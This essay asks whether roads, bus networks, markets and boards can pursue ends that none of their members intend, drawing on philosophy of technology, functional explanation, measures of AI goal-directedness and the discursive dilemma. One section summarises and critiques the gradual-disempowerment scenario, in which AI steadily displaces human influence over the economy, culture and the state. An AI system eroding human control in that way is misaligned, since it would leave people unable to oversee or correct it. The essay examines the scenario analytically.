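# Can sociotechnical systems pursue ends that no human participant intends?

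## Determinism, constructivism and the question of unintended ends

A sociotechnical system is a set of people, organisations, rules and machines that work only in combination. Examples include power grids, payment networks and city roads. Such systems regularly produce results that nobody in them chose, and people have argued since the nineteenth century about how to interpret this. Some hold that technology develops by a logic of its own and that society has to follow. Others hold that people decide at every stage, even if they later dislike their decisions. A narrower question within this debate is whether such a system can pursue an end that no person in it has in mind. Pursuing an end here means finding new means to the same result when the old means fail.

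Texas widened the Katy Freeway in Houston at a cost of $2.8 billion. Rush-hour travel times fell just after the new lanes opened, but the queues later returned. A highway lobby group went on citing the road as a success. *Lobbyist Holds Up Spectacular Example of the Futility of Widening Highways* (2015) examines official traffic records for two stretches of the road. It was published by Streetsblog, a site that campaigns for alternatives to the car, and reports that morning commute times grew by 30 percent and afternoon commute times by 55 percent between 2011 and 2014.

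Houston was also growing quickly in those years, so two stretches of one road can't show that the widening itself brought the traffic. Duranton and Turner (2011) provide better evidence in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, a study of cities across the United States. They found that driving rises in proportion to the length of interstate lanes, so a city that adds 10 percent more lane length ends up with roughly 10 percent more driving. Transport researchers call this induced demand. The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from commercial vehicles and from people who moved in. Little of it came from other kinds of road, so the new lanes did little to relieve traffic there.

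Texas A&M Transportation Institute (2025), by contrast, credits the state's road projects with keeping delay per mile in Houston and Dallas–Fort Worth about 39 percent below that of similarly sized cities, and reports a 34 percent fall in delay on one Dallas corridor after a rebuild. Both accounts may be right. Travel times on the Katy Freeway also fell at first, and a comparison between cities doesn't show what Houston's roads would be like with fewer lanes.

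The full lanes are, at least in part, an *effect* of the widening. The *purpose* of a made thing is what it is for, and the lanes were for faster journeys. An *intention* belongs to a person, who intends a result when they aim at it, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses waste as an example. A maker may know that the work will also produce by-products without intending to produce them or having any purpose for them. Foreseeing a result is therefore different from intending it, so a planner who widens a road knowing that it will clog again has foreseen the clogging but not intended it.

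Purpose and intention usually go together, because people give artefacts their functions. But a heart has a function even though, on the usual scientific view, nobody intended it to have one. Philosophers have no broadly accepted account of function that covers both hearts and machines, let alone the functions that social scientists find in institutions. If purpose always required an intention, a sociotechnical system could by definition have no purpose that its people lacked, but without an accepted account of function, the question remains open.

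The term "sociotechnical" comes from research in British coal mines. Around 1950, researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London studied pits that had switched to the mechanised "longwall" method of cutting coal. Small teams had previously done the whole job at their own pace, but the new equipment came with large shifts, each confined to one stage of the work. Output was disappointing and morale was poor. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, traced the trouble to the way machinery and work groups fitted together, so neither an engineer nor a psychologist could have found it alone. Such problems are harder to trace to anyone in larger systems. *Determining technology* (Swer, 2014) contrasts the tool in a user's hand with large systems that have both machines and humans as components. In these systems it is much less clear who is guiding the operation, and the activity often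 has no clear end.

### What "nobody intends it" can mean

The claim that no participant intends a result can mean several quite different things.

An end that no participant intends may be one that nobody foresees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consequences of decisions about design and use typically emerge only at the level of a whole society, far from the people who made the decisions, and are almost impossible to link to any particular decision. A planner who had never heard of induced demand would not foresee its effects, but might change the plan if told about it.

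An unintended result may also be one that everybody foresees and nobody wants. A commuter who joins the Katy Freeway at half past seven knows there will be a queue and that she is part of it. She drives anyway, because staying at home would cost her a day's pay and shorten the queue by only one car. Telling her about congestion is useless because she already understands it.

In other cases, each participant intends a part and nobody intends the whole. The highway department wants a wider road, a developer wants to sell houses near the exit, a family wants a garden and a supermarket wants parking. They all get what they want, but together they build a region where nobody can buy milk without a car, which none of them planned. A closely related problem in ethics is the problem of many hands, a phrase Dennis Thompson coined in 1980 for the difficulty of holding any one official responsible when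 knowledge and control are spread among many people.

The same traffic can fit different ones of these descriptions at different times. Ignorance may explain some early widenings, but it is a poor explanation now that the research has been in print for years. Yet Houston is rebuilding Interstate 45 for $13 billion to reduce congestion, one of several such projects described in Scientific American's *Widening Highways Doesn’t Fix Traffic. Here’s What Can*. Either the planners doubt the research or they also want other things from the road. It is also possible that somebody intends the result and keeps quiet about it, which anyone who studies these cases should rule out first.

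Ignorance is the least interesting of the three for the question of ends, because an effect that nobody foresaw may disappear once people notice it. If a result persists even though everyone knows about it and dislikes it, something other than a mistake must be keeping it in place. This does not establish that the system is pursuing the result, since many things persist without anything pursuing them.

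### Determinism

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its slogan comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Scholars still dispute whether he meant this literally.

People mean different things by "determinism". The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses in an essay for *Does Technology Drive History?*, the collection that Smith (1994) edited with Leo Marx. In the *normative* sense, technology governs a society when people let technical standards such as efficiency settle questions that they ought to settle by moral or political argument, and no longer ask whether they should. In the *law-like* sense (Bimber's word is "nomological"), the present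 state of technology and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future for society. In the *unintended consequences* sense, technology has effects that the people who build and use it neither foresee nor control.

Bimber thought that only the law-like account should be called determinism. On the normative account, people's attitudes determine what happens, rather than technology. On the unintended-consequences account, nothing need be determined, since a result can be surprising without being inevitable. The usual example of the law-like account is Heilbroner's *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), which is also the example given in The Frailest Thing's review of *Does Technology Drive History?*. According to the same review, Bimber also argued that a theory of history strict enough to count as determinism would be implausible, and that the debate should drop the language of determinism.

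Swer objects that Bimber's definition of determinism is useless because hardly anyone has ever held the view it describes. Most of the philosophers called determinists meant something looser, that technology shapes or limits what societies do. Swer seems to be right about how the term is used. Bimber's classification is still useful, because the question of unintended ends starts from the sense he rejects as not determinism at all. A person can deny that history follows laws and still think that nobody intends the queues on the Katy Freeway.

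In 2015 another political scientist, Allan Dafoe, argued for keeping the word "determinism", which he said critics mostly use to dismiss claims they dislike. He proposed to treat it as a family of claims that differ in emphasis. Some stress how far technology develops independently of what people want, and others how strongly it shapes the society that receives it. A person can accept one kind of claim without the other. For example, someone could think that governments choose freely which weapons to build, but that armies and states then have to reorganise around them. Someone else could think that inventions arrive more or less on schedule, but that societies take them up or ignore them as they please.

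Citing Dafoe, Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes a strong form of determinism, in which technology follows its own internal logic and determines social change, from a weaker form, in which technology and society influence each other but technology still takes precedence. Dafoe also argued that which camp is likely to be right depends mainly on scale. Up close, a historian finds engineers, customers and officials who could have done otherwise. Over long periods and whole societies, the choices look much narrower, and Dafoe suggests that military and economic competition narrows them. In the 1994 collection, the historian Thomas Hughes focused instead on a system's age. He thought constructivism best explains young systems and determinism mature ones.

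### Constructivism and the ground between

Social constructivism is a family of views holding that social groups decide, through interpretation and conflict, what a technology becomes. The best-known version dates from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work in 1984. *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology* (2025) summarises it as the view that different groups attach different meanings to the same artefact, and those meanings shape how it develops. Van de Poel, in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, finds it striking that this model gives no independent place to what is technically feasible at a given time. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) presents a milder constructivism, in which societies are not completely free to shape technology because established cultural, political and moral norms limit the uses open to them. Those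 limits are also social, so the concession is smaller than it looks. Historians who have studied the origins of technologies generally agree with the constructivists, at least in calling technologies social products that democracies can control.

Constructivism rules out a technology that runs itself, but it doesn't imply that no system has ends of its own. People may make every choice that leads to a result without any of them choosing the result, and this can happen repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this when it describes how the ethics of technology moved away from determinism and towards seeing technological development as the outcome of human choices, "although not necessarily the intended result of these choices".

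Van de Poel prefers a third position, co-evolution, on which technology and society change each other and neither determines the other. Van de Poel also assumes that new technology has consequences nobody could have fully anticipated, and that some aspects of it become very hard to change, at least partly for social reasons (money, power and the complexity of organisations). Van de Poel believes that this account describes the facts better than the other two positions, but admits that this is hard to demonstrate.

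Lock-in, the clearest case of technology becoming hard to change, occurs when the burden of leaving an established technology is greater than any single participant could bear or would gain by leaving. It typically results from path dependence, meaning that the outcome depended on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but don't know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time they know, it is so embedded, and so many investors and developers have a stake in it, that steering it is difficult or impossible. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and no law of history determines how technology develops.

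### Why the answer bears on AI

If someone intends a harmful result, others can argue with that person, vote them out or take them to court. Changing one person's mind has little effect when no one intends the result. A driver who switches to the bus frees a space on the Katy Freeway, and another driver takes it. People then have to find and change whatever keeps producing the result, which might be a price, a rule, a contract or the layout of a city.

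Some of the more worrying forecasts about AI have this structure. Gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, is the hypothesised loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. It could happen without any machine seizing power. In Jedlička's summary, AI takes over labour and economic decisions, AI-generated material floods the culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy without democratic participation. Jedlička objects that the scenario is still technologically deterministic at heart, because its feedback loops only make things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight about it, and the path might then branch or reverse.

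The strength of this objection depends on what "nobody intends it" means for AI. If people would lose influence because they failed to see it coming, Jedlička has a good reply, since societies do notice things and react. If they would lose it in plain view, as commuters lose their mornings, noticing is not enough, and the objection needs to explain how opposition would change the process.

Van de Poel points to one case where human control over technology already looks weak. Advocates of AI spending often argue that a country must invest heavily because its competitors will do the same and could overtake it. By arguing this, they help make their prediction come true. Each government hurries because the others do. An official who came to doubt the whole race could slow only their own country, and would then have to explain to voters why the others were ahead.

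## What it takes for a system to pursue an end

In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), the British management consultant Stafford Beer wrote that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought it a mistake to look for that purpose in anybody's intentions. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, animals and organisations, but he took his examples from his own bad experiences as a customer. One car maker moved spare parts slowly from one repair shop to another, and his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have been saving money on stock, but to Beer it was a system for not supplying spare parts. By the same reasoning, he held that the purpose of his local railway was to discourage him from travelling by train.

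Beer admitted that the examples might be absurd, but he used them to argue that observers assign a system its purpose. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, quotes his advice that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In *What is cybernetics?*, an address to a Spanish university, Beer (2002) called the dictum "bald fact" and a better starting point than the good intentions people usually attribute to organisations.

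Others have strengthened Beer's dictum. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that people designed a system to produce exactly the results it produces. The blogger nelhage thinks the dictum causes quarrels because people use it to mean two different things. Engineers take it as advice to check what a component really does. In political arguments, it more often means that a persistent harm is evidence that someone in charge secretly wants it. Beer's usage seems closer to the engineers'.

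Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the slogan in April 2025 by applying it literally. On that reading, a cancer hospital's purpose is to cure two-thirds of its patients, the Ukrainian military's purpose is to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the New York bus system's purpose is to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. These claims are plainly false. The hospital is trying to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure. The buses are for moving New Yorkers, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect.

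Many readers defended Beer's dictum that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID), and Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader cited Beer's remark that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. Alexander replied that such claims can be very useful. Iran's intelligence service, for example, constantly fails to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. An analyst who supposes that it is trying to keep them out will expect it to question staff and intercept messages. Without that assumption, the analyst would have no more reason to expect these activities than unrelated ones.

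The most careful defence came from Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. On Reddy's view, individuals have goals and systems have purposes. A system's behaviour is a good guide to its purpose when its incentives, rather than the difficulty of its task, explain its results. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow whatever its leaders say about innovation, and it could speed up by rewarding something else. The Ukrainian military can't improve its results so easily, because its task is hard. But this criterion still makes emitting carbon dioxide a purpose of the New York bus system, because the city could buy electric buses and so its own arrangements explain the exhaust.

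Alexander also imagines a government department that exists to emit carbon dioxide. People sometimes ride motorcycles along its network of pipes, so the department, like the bus system, both emits carbon dioxide and moves people. Alexander says the two obviously differ because the department is aimed at emission and the bus system at transport. That is true, but it doesn't tell an observer how to find out what a system is aimed at. One way is to stop the emissions and see whether anyone looks for another source. If New York bought electric buses, nobody at the transit agency would do so, whereas the department's staff would respond to capped pipes by finding another way to emit carbon dioxide, such as lighting bonfires.

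Jared Peterson, one of Alexander's readers, came close to this idea. He observed that some systems seem to adapt when people push against them and continue towards results nobody intended. Alexander granted that it could make sense to speak of purpose in an undesigned system with no humans in it, but thought "purpose" was the wrong word for something like a nuclear arms race. He may be right about the word, but an observer can still investigate whether a system behaves as Peterson described.

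### A scale with four steps

Beer's dictum runs together four kinds of result, all of which a city bus system can illustrate.

| Step | What it takes | In a bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended effect | Nobody aims at the result, whether or not anything keeps it in place | Exhaust fumes |
| Stable outcome | The result persists or returns after a disturbance, but the system finds no new means to it | Buses that bunch together |
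| Pursued end | The system keeps reaching the result by changing its means when the old ones stop working | Passengers who still get across the river after a bridge closes |
| Represented goal | A plan, mandate or objective inside the system records the end and guides what the system does | A punctuality target that dispatchers work to |

Buses on busy routes tend to bunch. A bus that falls behind finds more people waiting at each stop, takes longer to load them and falls further behind, while the bus after it finds fewer people and catches up. Dispatchers can space the buses out again, but the bunching soon returns. If passengers could board instantly, it would largely stop, and nothing in the system would bring it about some other way. The queues on the Katy Freeway probably belong on the same step. They came back after the freeway was widened, but if Houston charged drivers enough to keep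 the lanes clear at rush hour, nobody would look for a new way to restore them.

A represented goal has to guide behaviour, so a mission statement that everyone ignores doesn't count. The philosopher Christian List includes representation among his conditions for group agency, but representing a goal doesn't guarantee success, as the Iranian case shows. A system could also in principle pursue an end that no document or objective inside it records.

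The scale grades results rather than whole systems, and does not specify who, if anyone, intends them. Planners, for example, intend buses to carry passengers across the river, but the dispute is about pursued ends and represented goals that no participant intends.

### When an effect helps to explain its cause

Sociologists had a version of Beer's idea decades before him. In 1949 Robert Merton distinguished manifest functions, the consequences that participants intend and recognise, from latent functions, which they neither intend nor recognise. His best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which doesn't bring rain but strengthens the group by gathering scattered people together.

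Many sociologists and anthropologists went further and argued that the ceremony exists because it strengthens the group. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of a chapter by the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, names a sweeping form of this reasoning after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski. It holds that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them. A narrower principle, named after Merton, covers only benefits that people neither intend nor recognise.

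Either way, the explanation seems to run backwards, because the stronger group comes after the ceremony. Elster complained that Marxists who explained events by "the interests of capital" were doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* quotes his 1982 charge that they "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". He demanded a feedback loop, in which the ceremony strengthens the group without anyone intending or recognising this, and the stronger group then helps to keep the ceremony going. Showing that ceremonies strengthen groups establishes only the first half of this loop. The second half would hold if, for example, villages that held ceremonies stayed together through dry years, while others broke up and their customs disappeared.

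Elster's main opponent was the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wanted to present Marx's theory of history as scientifically as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) counts both among the founders of a movement that brought the methods of mainstream philosophy and economics to Marx's questions. Cohen argued that a functional explanation can be sound before anyone knows the mechanism. It rests on a law of the form "if (if A, then B), then A", which means that where a practice would have a certain effect, the practice comes about. Observers can support such a law with many instances. Naturalists before Darwin, for example, could see that animals' organs suit their way of life and reasonably infer that the organs' usefulness had something to do with their presence. Researchers can identify the mechanism later, and it may turn out to be a person's intention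 or a process of selection like Darwin's.

Elster replied that a third factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose that towns where a festival would unite the inhabitants generally hold festivals. Wealth might explain both the festivals and their unifying effect, because rich towns can pay for a festival and their inhabitants have the leisure to enjoy it together. Cohen's law would then hold even though the unity played no part in causing the festival.

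An old claim about unemployment shows what goes wrong without a loop. Some Marxists held that capitalists keep a "reserve army" of unemployed workers to hold wages down. Employers as a class might well benefit from such an army. But a single employer who stops hiring while another worker would still bring in a profit bears the whole cost, and rival firms get most of the benefit of cheaper labour. Each employer therefore has a reason to keep hiring. Cohen can still say that some loop might exist, but until someone finds it, nobody knows what would make the result go away, which is what anyone who wants to change the system needs to know.

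A feedback loop, in which an effect helps sustain its cause, isn't enough for pursuit either. The economist Friedrich Hayek described how a path forms in a wood. One walker takes the easiest way through and tramples it slightly, which makes it easier for the next walker, and so on until there is a clear path that nobody planned. But if the ground were bare rock and feet left no mark, no path would form, and walkers wouldn't start painting arrows on the rock to make up for it. The path is a stable outcome rather than an end the system pursues, because nothing in the system would compensate if the usual process failed.

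According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, modern discussions of functional explanation usually begin with the philosopher Ernest Nagel, around the 1950s. Nagel looked for compensation, in which a change in one part of a system cancels a disturbance elsewhere, as when a body sweats in hot weather. This requires more than a loop, but a thermostat still meets the requirement, and whether a thermostat pursues anything is a long-standing puzzle in the subject.

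### Acting differently in a different world

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. An observer can work from its physics, as with a rock rolling downhill, or from its design, as with an alarm clock. The observer can also treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what it would reasonably do given them, which Dennett called the intentional stance. This is the only practical way to play against a chess computer, because nobody can follow the electronics. On Dennett's view, a system has goals to the extent that the intentional stance helps to predict it. Alexander's argument about Iranian intelligence applies the same idea to an organisation.

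Assuming that a system has a goal can yield correct predictions even when it has none. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a water pipe. An observer who assumes the rock wants to stop the water will predict its behaviour perfectly. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would sit where it was and let the water past. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues accordingly define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way (the adaptation test).

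They work it through with a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes where it means to with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that chooses right can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. Its chances, and those of a mouse that chooses left, are:

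Right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese goes right if the cheese is probably there. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the mouse should go left instead. When the cheese is back on the right but the floor is so icy that the mouse slides to the opposite side three times out of four, its best plan is to set off to the left. The behavior of a mouse that learned to do this would be hard to explain without mentioning the cheese.

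Kenton and colleagues turn the example into a general procedure. They draw a causal diagram that pairs every variable with a second variable representing the rule behind it. One rule determines where the cheese tends to be, and another determines how the mouse chooses. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and records which other rules change in response. An algorithm can then use these records to identify which variables are decisions and which outcomes the decisions serve.

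The change must last over many trials so that the mouse has a chance to learn. Moving the cheese once, while the mouse isn't looking, proves nothing about what the mouse is after. Similarly, a ministry that behaves the same way the day after a reform may only be slow to adjust.

A thermostat considered on its own fails the test. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still turn the device on whenever the room was cold, making it colder. Its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat passes the test only when considered together with the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most AI systems that learn by trial and reward. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, but the behaviour no longer adapts once training stops.

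Much of what happens in old institutions is like the thermostat. A clerk copies a form from an earlier form, and the form doesn't change when its effects do. Whether the institution as a whole passes the test depends on what shaped it and whether that process is still running. Suppose the bakeries in a town set their prices by habit, and those whose habits lose money close down. If the price of flour doubles, then a few years later the surviving bakeries charge more than the old ones did, even though no baker has reconsidered their prices. The trade passes the test even though no single bakery does, provided that the closures count as part of the trade.

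Competitive selection, unlike a thermostat's designer, has no intentions, so it could lead a system to pursue an end that nobody intended. That end need not be good for the people involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of evolutionary reasoning, what helps a practice spread need not serve the interests of those who follow it. If bakeries stop closing, perhaps because the council starts to subsidise every failing one, the trade's habits stay as they are and it no longer adapts.

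### Measuring goal-directedness

The adaptation test has a yes-or-no result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction to measure goal-directedness by degree. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

An agent can have a goal and be bad at reaching it, so the observer can't assume it will always choose the best option. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random (highest-entropy) behaviour that would achieve it on average. The prediction then assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected score and β represents the agent's competence.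 The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. The observer uses the β that best fits the agent's behaviour.

In their example, a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. It earns +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, which correctly predicts the 80 percent. The logarithm of the probability that the observer assigned to the mouse's actual move then averages 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Assigning equal probability to both moves would give log 0.5, about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

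Doubling all the rewards leaves the score unchanged, and a system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. Less intuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Larger decision problems permit higher scores, so comparing the score of a committee that meets once a year with that of a stock exchange would be misleading.

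The measure also has trouble distinguishing ends from side effects. If a transit agency's only choice is whether to send out its diesel buses each morning, sending them out is the best option whether its goal is to carry passengers or to emit carbon dioxide, so both goals get the same score. Switching to electric buses would distinguish the two goals, because the agency would still schedule buses to suit passengers even though running them no longer emitted carbon dioxide. Changing the consequences of a system's actions is therefore more informative than watching it, however closely, for telling an end from a by-product.

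### How much depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of the smaller problems they raise is that a measure based on behaviour can miss a goal that can't be reached. If there is no cheese in a grid, a mouse searching for cheese may look just like a mouse wandering about. A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can rule out some of these descriptions by swapping the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, but there will always be finer ones left.

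Rajcic and Søgaard's most relevant example for institutions involves two mice. If each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the causal diagram contains a cycle, and the calculation that worked for one mouse no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle two mice, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, so these methods would be hard to apply to all the drivers in a city. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they propose to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting agents.

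An observer can avoid some of this by treating the whole city as one unit, changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it adapts. But then the observer has chosen to draw the boundary around the city. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each of these conditions depends on a prior commitment by the observer, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has, in a sense, the goal of doing so. They add that Kenton and colleagues themselves say their method depends on which variables the modeller includes.

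Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, but their main point, that agency depends on the observer's frame, is hard to fault. The bakeries have already shown this, since the verdict for a single shop differs from the verdict for the trade. The verdict is still not a matter of taste, because two observers who agree on what belongs to the system, what they will change and how long they will wait can run the same experiment and get the same answer. Speed works the same way, since observers who share a frame of reference can agree on it. An observer also can't make any system an agent just by choosing a frame. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees never changes its output, so it doesn't adapt, whichever changes the observer decides to count as adaptation.

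A claim that a system pursues an end is incomplete until it includes what change the system would resist, who would resist it, and how soon. "The housing market pursues high prices" can't be tested until it is restated as a prediction that could turn out to be false, such as "If a city legalises taller buildings, homeowners and councils will find other ways to block construction within ten years."

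### Whether the adapting is all done by people

One objection to the housing example is that when homeowners and councillors find new ways to block construction, the people have adapted, not the market. Max Weber made the general point a century ago. He did not object to people talking as though states and companies make plans, but he held that sociologists must treat these bodies solely as the results of what particular persons do, since only persons act for reasons that others can understand. Philosophers call this position methodological individualism, and Elster thought it trivially true.

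In one sense, a system's adaptation surely depends on the people in it. If everyone in a town disappeared, its bakery trade would not adapt to anything. But explaining how a system adapts doesn't show that it fails to adapt, just as explaining a mouse's neurons doesn't show that the mouse isn't seeking cheese. J. W. N. Watkins, a philosopher who defended individualism in the 1950s, called explanations that reach down to individuals "rock-bottom" and all others "half-way". He conceded that a half-way explanation may be true, though incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fall in violent crime in the United States during the 1990s. If researchers established that crime fell because there were fewer young men, they would have made a real discovery without knowing what any criminal was thinking.

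The individualist has a stronger case with results like Hayek's path. If a tree falls across it, walkers go round and soon tread out a new stretch. This follows entirely from each walker's wish to get through the wood, even though the path seems to have found a new way to exist. Treating the path as an end doesn't help us predict anything more. Many supposed purposes of social systems are probably like this, and looking for the participants' own reasons is a good way to identify them.

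Some results depend much less on particular people. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that a belief can be stable in a population without being stable in anyone. If ten percent of people lose their faith every year and another ten percent find it, the level of religion stays the same while its members change. But the level is stable only because the gains and losses balance. If conversions stopped, it would fall, and nothing in the example would push it back up. To tell whether a system was pursuing a result, an observer would have to replace the people, or change their reasons for taking part, then block the usual route to the result and see whether the system still reached it another way.

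A bus agency would probably count as a system that pursues an end. Its dispatchers may care about passengers, about promotion, or only about getting home on time, but when a bridge closes, the buses still take another route. A complete account of one dispatcher's motives might never mention the people at the bus stop, but it would have to include the rules that tie her pay to getting them across the river. Those rules existed before she was hired, though in this case somebody wrote them for that purpose.

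## Organisations that decide what none of their members accepts

Whoever wrote the bus agency's rules wanted passengers to get across the river. But a decision procedure can commit an organisation to something that none of its members wants. Suppose a company's three directors have agreed to build a plant if there is enough demand for the product, the site is safe and the company can afford the work. Each director thinks that one of these conditions fails, but a different one in each case.

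| | Enough demand? | Safe site? | Affordable? | Build the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (3–0) |

The directors unanimously reject the plant if they vote on it directly, but they must build it if they vote on the conditions and have to act on the results.

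Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes the same pattern in a worker-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. The workers can vote on the conditions, which Pettit calls the premise-centred procedure, or on the outcome, which he calls the conclusion-centred procedure. A group can't be sure of both following its members' majority view on every question and keeping its own views consistent. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

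The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found a milder form of this problem in courts. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if the contract was valid and the defendant broke it. Suppose one judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only the breach, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but only one judge thinks the defendant is liable. With two conditions, someone always accepts both, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. A group therefore needs at least three conditions before it can approve them all while every member rejects the conclusion.

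Many patterns of votes produce such conflicts. All three conditions for the plant win a majority in 64 patterns. In 42 of these, most of the directors are against building, and in 6 of those 42, all three are. Real directors read the same reports and often agree, so the conflict is presumably less common in practice than these counts suggest.

The directors could avoid the problem by voting only on the plant, but many bodies don't have that choice. Courts must apply legal doctrine, and promotions committees set criteria. Other groups run into the dilemma over time, because their earlier decisions limit their later ones. Pettit imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes, promises in June to spend more on defence, and votes in September on the rest of its spending. One member would pay for defence by cutting other programmes, another would cut defence to pay for other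 programmes, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's position is consistent, but majority votes would commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

Pettit argues that a party like this would become a laughing stock, so its earlier decisions must settle some later ones. It could also withdraw an earlier promise, but nobody would take it seriously if it always did so. The directors could likewise notice that they all oppose the plant and reopen the question of demand. They have to build only if they treat their votes on the conditions as final.

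### Why a different voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. They considered every possible rule for combining members' judgements on connected questions into group judgements. They required the group's judgements to be complete (the group takes a position on every question), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts).

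List and Pettit then set three conditions for the rule. Under *universal domain*, it must work for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are rational. *Anonymity* means it makes no difference which member holds which view. *Systematicity* means the rule treats all questions alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict. No rule can meet all three conditions and always produce judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed, even if the group judges only two separate claims and their combination.

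The contract case shows why. Two judges think that the contract was valid, two think that the defendant broke it, and two think that the defendant is not liable. Anonymity and systematicity together require the court to treat claims with equally many supporters in the same way, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold the defendant liable, which implies that the contract was valid, a claim it has just rejected. Changing the number of votes a claim needs to pass doesn't help, because the three claims still have equal support.

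A group therefore has to give up at least one requirement. It can give up universal domain if its members can be ordered from left to right so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. Majority voting is then consistent if the number of members is odd. The three directors can't be ordered this way, because whoever is in the middle would be the only one to reject one of the conditions. A group can also give up anonymity by letting one person decide, or by letting a few people settle any conflicts. List and Pettit think that many companies implicitly give their directors this authority.

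Another option is to leave some questions open. If a group votes on *k* questions and accepts only claims that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support, it will never contradict itself. The board has four questions, so a claim would need more than three-quarters of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. The directors would then agree only that the company shouldn't build, and would leave every condition undecided. But a group that decides so little may be unable to get much done. The premise-centred procedure instead gives up systematicity, because the group votes on some questions and deduces its answers to the others. It gives the board a full and consistent set of judgements, but one of them is that the company should build the plant.

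### The case for group agents

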